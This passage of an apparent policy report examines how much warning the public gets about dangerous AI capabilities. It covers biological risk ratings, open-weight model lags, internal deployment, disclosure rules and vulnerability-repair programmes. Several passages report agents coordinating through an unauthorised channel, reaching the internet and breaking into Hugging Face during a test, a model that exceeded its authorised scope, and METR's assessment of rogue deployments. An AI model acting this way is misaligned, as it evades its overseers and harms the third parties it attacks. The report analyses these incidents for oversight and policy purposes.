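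On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks with other software, and treated it as High. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, also said the evidence was not definitive (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that recent gains, though each looked minor, could together carry a model past it. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, presented the decision as an example for other developers. In August OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

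The test results for ChatGPT agent are mixed. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, every model scored above 63 per cent, the score of a strong PhD biologist, but below the 80 per cent that the experts' most common answers would have scored. On questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. On a set of virology questions, even the older GPT-4o beat the human average, and the new model did no better than its predecessors.

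SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, did find a gain. On ten very hard questions that require a thorough literature search, ChatGPT agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. OpenAI also asked seven experts to each spend three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it would help graduate students a great deal, but that beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of its errors could have set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts were most concerned about resourceful, persistent novices.

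OpenAI focuses on biology because it considers biological attacks potentially more severe, and it also uses the biological results as an indicator for chemical weapons. Its chemical rating is therefore based largely on biological tests.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two levels of its own, which it explained in September 2026. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

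| Level | Who gets the help | What they could make | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Medium | Experts | Known threats | Deep Research, February 2025: reached |
| OpenAI's High | Novices | Known threats | ChatGPT agent, July 2025, and GPT-5, August 2025: treated as reached |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known weapons | Mythos 5, June 2026, and Opus 5, July 2026: treated as reached. Mythos 5.1, September 2026: judged reached |
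| Anthropic's CB-2 | Groups without rare expert talent | Novel weapons | All three models: judged not reached |

High and CB-1 are similar, but a "novice" may not be the same as someone with "a basic technical background," and each company decides for itself how much evidence it needs.

Anthropic's lower level has been relevant since Opus 4, so the newer information in the 2026 documents concerns novel weapons. In February Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". In June Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that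 without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Even CB-1 was partly an assumption for Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic also "treated" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. By September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had them. This wording is firmer, but it may not reflect a new kind of evidence. Anthropic thought the weaker Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people unable to make such weapons themselves, though again with some uncertainty.

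The definitions of the levels can also change between models. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but its doubt about Opus 4.6 concerned the kind of group the old description mentioned. An observer therefore cannot assume that "below CB-2" meant the same thing in February as in September.

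### The gpt-oss study

On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after treating ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It had first tested how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests, which assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology questions while it used a web browser. They compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and with three open models.

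| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Mistakes in procedures not available online | Worse | Better than all three |

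On four further tests by SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical know-how, whereas Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss led by one point. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also lists o3 with the highest score on that test. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released one. The gap is so small that the order of the two models matters little.

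An open model, gpt-oss, came close to o3 on several biology tests less than four months after o3's release in April. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, open models took more than nine months to outscore o3. The lag in biology may therefore be shorter than the general one, but the comparison favours gpt-oss, because OpenAI had retrained it with its own advanced methods and never released the retrained version, whereas the index measures models as their developers released them.

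The other open models were also at a disadvantage because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain them, so the study underestimates what an attacker could get from them. Two of the three, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while the work was under way. OpenAI concluded that these two had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of biological capability available in open models. This conclusion concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already download. If every developer considers only marginal risk, each can correctly find that its own model adds little while successive releases together reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI also judged gpt-oss to be below High in absolute terms, even after retraining. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek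 and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

OpenAI had described its models before ChatGPT agent as on the cusp of High. If that included o3, by August 2025 a well-funded group could have brought an open model to roughly the level OpenAI had warned about in February. Six months is within the usual range for open models to catch up.

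OpenAI tried to limit what gpt-oss knew about biology by removing hazardous material from its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. A stricter filter might work better, but this result suggests that biological knowledge tends to come with general ability. That gives some justification for using the general lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate the biological lag when no one has measured it.

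### A trial with 153 novices

The tests above measure a model's answers, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured what people could do with those answers. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the tasks, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

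Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but this too could be chance (*P* = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

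The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and forecasters had also expected far more people to finish, predicting 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds from 6.6 per cent would mean a completion rate of about 12 per cent, so even if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would probably have missed it.

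Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibility that AI has no effect or reduces success, although the analysis gives about an 85 per cent probability that AI helps. The upper end of the interval makes a gain of more than 2.6 times per task unlikely for these users and models.

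Some of the models in the trial had prompted the precautionary judgements. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The trial therefore partly tests the warnings of 2025, and it gives them little support, at least for novices with eight weeks and no teacher. It does not refute them, because the experts who tried ChatGPT agent were worried about resourceful novices who persist, and a small trial can easily miss a few such people. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some respects, since it supplied the equipment and materials and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

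How far the result applies to newer models depends on why AI helped so little. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on another task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used the models more were not more successful. Better models should make fewer mistakes, and people are learning to use them, but the need for manual skill may change slowly. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

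The trial also complicates the comparison of open and closed models. On the multiple-choice test of practical know-how, o3 outscored most PhD biologists, yet novices with access to o3 were no more likely to finish the core tasks. If an open model matches o3 on that test, it is still uncertain how much it would help a novice in a laboratory.

### Dating a precautionary warning

Observers could check the cyber forecast of April 2026 because testers can count complete exploits, and by that count GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview. Biology has no such public count. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* likewise proposes laboratory studies of novices on harmless tasks.

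Much of the detail is also secret, for good reason. SecureBio keeps several of its question sets private. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent partly succeeded at a test of obtaining a pathogen by evading a well-established control, but OpenAI did not name the control. Naming it might have helped an attacker, but the people responsible for the control could not tell from the public document that their defences needed attention.

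Toner's claim that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun in 2025 has held up only in part. Toner counts the buffer from the first clear forecast, so it can begin before any model has the capability (*F* before *C*). OpenAI's February statement was a real forecast, since it correctly predicted the company's own decision in July, and Anthropic independently reached a similar decision in May. But the forecast was not yet clear, because both companies were acting on a risk they could not rule out, and Hong's trial did not show that the models of that summer gave novices much help.

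The end of the buffer is even harder to date, because it depends on which closed model first had the capability.

- If GPT-5 had it, then on the general index open models caught up in April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 outscored GPT-5. Defenders would have had about fourteen months from the Deep Research statement, or nine from the rating of ChatGPT agent.
- If it arrived only with Mythos 5 in June 2026, the usual lag of four to nine and a half months puts an open match between October 2026 and March 2027.
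- If no closed model has it yet, the lag has not started.

The capability's arrival dates in the first two cases are ten months apart, which is more than the five and a half months of uncertainty in the lag. Better measurements of how quickly open models follow would therefore do little to date this threat. A larger trial with current models would do more, because it would help to show when the capability arrived.

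The time that countermeasures need varies just as widely. Toner's list for biosecurity includes protective equipment, which a government could start buying in a nine-month buffer, and a universal flu vaccine, which is a research problem with no completion date. For a project like the vaccine, waiting until someone confirms the capability would leave at most the lag before open-weight models catch up, which is almost certainly too short. A precautionary finding comes early enough to start work on slow defences, but it doesn't show how much time is left to finish them.

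## Internal models that the public does not see

Published lags count from a closed model's release, but developers keep some models to themselves.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. Employees may use the model to write code, run experiments or direct groups of AI agents for weeks or months before any customer gets it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranks this use among the company's highest-risk work because it gives an advanced model access to tools and sensitive systems. Developers also train research models that they never intend to sell. Epoch AI warns that its index misses unreleased models. Its May 2026 table listed one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, without a score.

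### The true lead and the published lag

Suppose closed developers keep each new model in house for six months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after release. An open model then arrives ten months after the capability first existed. If developers publish their findings on release day, *F* − *C* is six months and the warning time is 10 − 6 = 4 months. The warning time is shorter if the findings come out later, and longer only if a developer shares them before release. The operators of the industrial controllers, who need ten months, would finish just in time if they heard on the day the capability first existed, but six months late if they heard on release day.

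Suppose closed developers stop releasing models. The table measures capability in months of progress, starting from the best open model at the time releases stop. Internal models keep gaining a month of progress every month. Open models also do so until they match the last closed release, then progress at half that rate because their developers have no newer closed model to copy or distil.

| Months since releases stopped | Best internal model | Best public closed model | Best open model | Published score gap | Published lag | True lead |
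|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 months |
| 12 | 22 | 4 | 8 | open ahead by 4 | none | 14 months |

The score gap shrinks steadily, while the published lag stays at four months and then drops to zero when an open model matches the last closed release. By month 12 open models lead every public ranking, although internal models' true lead has grown to 14 months. Someone reading the rankings would conclude that closed models no longer predict what open models will be able to do. In month 16 an open model reaches level 10, the level of the best internal model when releases stopped. Outsiders would first learn of this capability from that release, more than a year after a company had it.

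The true lead grows because of the assumption that open developers slow down. If they kept their pace, the true lead would stay at ten months, but the published lag would still fall to zero.

Companies need customers, so they are unlikely to stop releasing models entirely, but some releases are already restricted. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Anyone can run general tests on Fable 5, but its safeguards prevent the public from measuring how well the underlying model can attack a network.

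Governments can also delay a model's public release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the US government barred the release of OpenAI's latest model in June over its cyber risks, then lifted the restriction at the end of the month. Such a delay gives defenders more time to prepare only if someone tells them what the model can do.

### Four models that outsiders learned about late

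Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, the date on the model's *System Card* (2026), but its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, evaluated an early version in March and published the result on 8 May. METR publishes a measurement only once the model is public, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An outside organisation therefore had test results for the model before the public knew it existed.

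The weights of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview on exploits, were published about 143 days after the April announcement and about 185 days after 24 February. Counting from February, nearly a quarter of the lead had passed before the public announcement. The delay probably reduced the public's advance warning by that much at most, because Epoch AI found the April version much stronger than the early one, so the capability that worried Anthropic may not have existed for the whole six weeks. For the same reason, anyone who saw only the March results would have underestimated the model that Anthropic announced.

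OpenAI gave earlier notice of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI began giving the model to selected customers on 3 September, so defenders had 27 days' notice.

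The August notice gave no test scores. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, supplied them and confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it built an attack on a well-protected browser that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. OpenAI did not name the browser, but it was reporting the two V8 flaws to the engine's maintainers so they could fix them.

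GPT-6.1 Astra never had such a notice. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model withheld for its behaviour may still be the most capable one in existence, but it would not appear in public rankings.

OpenAI disclosed the fourth model only because of the July attack on Hugging Face. When Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible, and suggested that it was either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that two of its own models were responsible, and that it had reduced their refusals of cyber requests for the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research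 prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

If observers had accepted the open-weight explanation, they would have concluded that open models could already carry out such an attack. Hidden models can therefore make open models look more dangerous than they are, as well as make closed models look weaker.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the prototype to training runs that began in May and June. The prototype drove the main attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits, so a model already on sale had part of the hidden capability. OpenAI took the incident as a sign that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities, but it gave no date.

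| Model | Inside the developer | Outsiders learned of it | Customers got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | In use from 24 February | 7 April, 42 days later | 7 April, selected organisations |
| OpenAI's research prototype | In training from May or June | 21 July, 3 to 12 weeks later | Never planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early August | 7 August, the day after OpenAI's conclusion | From 3 September, selected customers |
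| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September | 28 September, from a newspaper | October release shelved |

Where both dates are known, the delay was a matter of weeks, well short of the six months in the thought experiment. On this evidence, the published lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks probably understates the true lead by a month or two. But the start dates for both Astra models are unknown, and the list includes only models that outsiders eventually heard about, so it would miss a strong model that a company kept secret for a year without an accident or a leak.

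### What developers have to report

Disclosure rules mostly take effect when a developer releases a model, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers internal use. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a report when they make a new model available to others, but not when they keep a model to themselves. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

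A capability that appeared just after one summary might not be covered by another for three months, which is between two-fifths and three-quarters of a four-to-seven-month lag. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks, which could fit entirely between two summaries. A company could also summarise an assessment without giving the test scores or dates that a forecaster needs.

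SB 53 separately gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the July intrusion qualifies, because the agents escaped during a test of hacking rather than of deception.

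A reporting deadline also depends on the company understanding what it has found. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI then restarted its cyber evaluations, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

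Developers subject to the European Union's AI Act must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. This can be well before release, but the notice mainly establishes that a large model exists. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a much fuller report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never planned to sell, would not have triggered this deadline.

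New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. This would help defenders in a case like July's, but not in one like Astra's, where a company finds a dangerous ability in testing without any incident. The US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a system built around releases misses some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models that companies use internally.

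Company policies fill part of the gap. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, requires the company's published Risk Reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic decides could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This leaves the decision to the company that has the most to lose from disclosure.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with access to internal models can see a capability before release without relying on the developer's summary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise of this kind, carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the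 exercise to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were about to release anything.

METR assessed the risk that internal agents might start a rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected this to change substantially within months. Four months after the assessment ended, OpenAI's agents were coordinating through an unauthorised channel and breaking into another company. The agents were initially running in an authorised test, so the case does not quite fit METR's definition, but it is close enough to suggest that an outsider with access to internal models can spot a danger early.

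METR's exercise would need changes before it could serve as an indicator for open models. Companies could withdraw without an announcement at any point before they approved the use of their private information. They could also remove private details, and METR objected only when it thought the omission mattered a good deal to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities. That was a reasonable concession to get four competitors to take part, but estimating the true lead requires those comparisons.

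METR gained closer access after the July intrusion. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR (2026), OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in the report. The report came out on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Evaluators who arrive only after an incident can explain the capability involved, but it is too late for them to give early warning of it.

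Evaluators embedded in the companies would see models before release. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. How much warning this gives will depend on what the evaluators may publish and when. If they had to wait for a model's release to publish, as METR did with Mythos Preview, they would know about a dangerous model before the people who need to prepare for it.

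A developer can also publish only part of a report. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview but showed the full text to an internal review team and to technical staff more broadly, and promised it to some external reviewers. It asked the reviewers to judge whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives readers some confidence that the missing passages do not change the conclusion, although Anthropic still chose what to write.

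### Silence, public notice and confidential notice

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about an unreleased model. Describing a new attack method could help criminals use it, and advertising an unusually capable model could attract people who want to steal its weights. Customers may put off buying the current model if they know that a better one exists. An announcement may also spur developers of open-weight models to work faster, which would shorten the advance warning it provides.

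Announcing a finding can reduce the warning time by speeding up rivals. If a company announces a finding *x* months earlier than it otherwise would have, and the announcement makes open developers release a matching model *y* months sooner, the warning time changes by *x* − *y*. Early disclosure helps defenders as long as *y* is smaller than *x*. Nobody has measured *y*, and GLM-5.3 is a poor guide to it because Z.ai may have been training its models on hacking tasks anyway.

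Security is a stronger reason to keep a model's methods secret than to keep its level of capability secret. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems, without explaining how. The announcement gave open developers little help in training a similar model, but it gave companies with old or exposed software a reason to speed up repairs. Competition could justify leaving out the model's name, size and release date, but neither reason justifies hiding the existence of a dangerous capability from everyone.

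Fear of the government's reaction also gives companies a reason to stay silent. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that executives might hesitate to report dangerous biological capabilities in their next model unless they are required to. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI gave executives grounds to hesitate, because a company that volunteers bad news may lose the right to sell its product. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that officials would then act only on what they happened to hear about, and whatever developers hid would go unregulated. Losing warning time would matter most in biology, where defences take longest to prepare.

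A confidential notice to the government would avoid most of the drawbacks of a public one, because it need not alert rivals, customers or thieves. If the law required the notice, executives would not have to decide whether to volunteer it. For forecasting, a useful notice would give the date on which the model reached the capability, test results with the safeguards switched off, and the kinds of system at risk. It would have to arrive within days of the finding, because open-weight models could have nearly caught up by the time a quarterly report arrived. If every major developer sent one, officials could calculate the true lead of closed models over open-weight ones, which nobody outside the companies can do at present.

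But such a notice would preserve the indicator only for the officials who received it. Epoch AI and other independent researchers would still have to measure the lag from public releases, and could not check an official claim that open models were ten months behind rather than four. In the United States, even that oversight could be hard to maintain. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that the government plans to classify its decisions about which models count as frontier. He warns that once the information is secret and the process hard to audit, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to act. He would rather give more of the work to independent evaluators and civilian agencies. He also favours stronger protection for whistleblowers and an incident investigator modelled on the US agency that examines transport accidents.

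The public could keep part of the indicator if the government had to publish some of what it learned after a fixed delay. A single figure for how many months the best internal model was ahead of the best public one would let outsiders correct the published lag without naming the company. The figure would need to be approximate, because if only one or two companies were far ahead, rivals could probably guess which. Warnings about a particular capability would need to be quicker and more specific, because the operators of the controllers cannot start preparing until officials tell them their equipment is at risk, however early the company told the government.

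## Whether findings reach defenders in time

Defenders can receive a finding in three forms. The first is a general warning, such as Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, that some kind of attack will soon become cheaper. The second is a report of a specific flaw, which shows a product's maker what to repair. The third is access to the capable model, which lets the maker search its own code, including private code that nobody outside the company can check.

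A warning can go to everyone at once, but details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Whoever finds a flaw therefore usually tells only the product's maker until a fix exists, commonly for up to 90 days. People can also use a capable model to find flaws in products that aren't theirs, so developers have given only a few organisations access to their strongest models.

| What defenders receive | Main channels in 2026 | Who got it | What they still had to do |
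|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Anthropic's announcement, central banks | Anyone who followed the news | Work out which systems are at risk and protect them |
| Specific flaws | Private reports to makers, the US clearinghouse Gold Eagle | Makers, then their customers through updates | Check the report, write a fix, install it |
| Use of the model | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak | Chosen organisations | Find the flaws, then fix them and install the fixes |

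### General warnings

Governments repeated the April warning within days. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest American banks about Mythos Preview, and that the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". These warnings went first to organisations that have large security departments and probably needed them least.

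A general warning is enough for the operator of a water plant to start work that helps against flaws nobody has found yet, such as disconnecting old equipment from the internet or arranging to install updates faster, even if the warning doesn't identify which machines have flaws.

Attackers also get in by routes other than software flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers used a software flaw in 20 per cent of breaches, stolen passwords in 22 per cent and deceptive emails in 16 per cent. The security company Mandiant put the share for software flaws at 33 per cent of the cases where it could identify the route. An organisation that responded to the April warning only by installing updates would have left most of these routes open.

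### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos Preview. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. They could use the model to search their own products and open-source software for vulnerabilities, and many had been doing so for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to organisations that work on open-source security.

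Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, again without naming them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a particular hospital group or equipment maker had access to the model.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme combines GPT models with a product called Codex Security to make checking and repairing flaws more efficient, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. In September OpenAI planned to widen access through the programme and relax its cyber safeguards there. A personal blog post by jyn, *a year to fix security*, describes Glasswing and Daybreak as the American companies' effort to get flaws repaired before cheap open models could exploit them.

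### The June order and Gold Eagle

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary process for showing models to the government before release and covers the handling of flaws. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* stresses that the order rules out mandatory licensing. In July the agencies were still working out the details of early access.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 42 days after the order. The Treasury runs it with the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and infrastructure. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

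Gold Eagle is meant to help with duplicate and mistaken reports of flaws. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes software that CISA launched later to take in reports, check them and remove duplicates. Reports that pass go to VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure with makers. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle should then quickly pass confirmed flaws to makers, government agencies and infrastructure operators.

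The White House's Gold Eagle initiative cannot force anyone to repair a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described it mainly as a way to coordinate repairs, and reported at the launch that the administration had not explained who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief. Companies that shared information also faced legal uncertainty, since the law protecting them was due to expire on 30 September.

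*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) interviewed experts who thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, though they expected it to help organisations decide what to repair first. Joshua Copeland, a security director quoted by TechTarget, wanted it to require minimum evidence for each report and to prioritise flaws that attackers are already using. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf feared that too many automated alerts would leave staff tired and confused about what to do first.

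There is little evidence yet on which of them is right. Commey points out that the July announcement said Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no figures on how fast the flaws were fixed or how much harm this prevented.

### What Glasswing's members gained

Glasswing's effect is easier to measure because publicly disclosed flaws get an entry in an international register, usually when a fix comes out. Mosk compared the number of entries for the twelve launch partners and IBM with the number for 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of these firms could have joined. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

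The equation for firm *i* in month *t* is

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* × *G*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *N* is the number of flaws disclosed and *G* is 1 once a member has access and 0 otherwise. The term *α* removes lasting differences between firms, such as size, and *δ* removes changes that affect every firm in the same month. What is left for *β* is the members' extra growth after they got the model, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder.

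Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, which means members disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19) than they would have if their disclosures had grown in line with the Chinese firms'. That is about 36 extra flaws per member per month, on top of the usual 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do serious damage rose even more, to about two and a half times the earlier level, so the increase was not just trivial bugs.

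The size of the effect depends on the statistical model and the comparison group.

| Comparison | Period ends | Extra disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | September | about 120% |
| 267 Chinese firms, using a model for raw counts | September | about 210% |
| 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | September | about 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | May | about 40% |

The 26 non-Chinese firms include security companies, chip makers and banks. The comparison with them ends in May because some may have joined Glasswing in June. A standard 95 per cent interval for the estimate runs from a fall of 5 per cent to a doubling. In another test, designed for small numbers of treated firms, chance would rarely produce an effect this large (*p* = 0.031).

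The estimated effect is two-thirds smaller in the fairer comparison, but much of that drop may come from ending the comparison in May, because the effect grew over time. Relative to the Chinese firms, members' disclosures were about 27 per cent above their February level in the month they got access and 68 per cent above it a month later, and most of the larger gains came after that. The average for those two months is not far from the fairer comparison's 40 per cent, though the two calculations use different starting points.

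### What the two comparison groups can show

The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because they never had Mythos Preview, but they differ from the members in other ways. Most are much smaller. They had Chinese AI tools but could not officially use other American models either, so part of the members' measured gain could come from models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Mosk allowed for a separate change in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and still found an effect from Mythos Preview.

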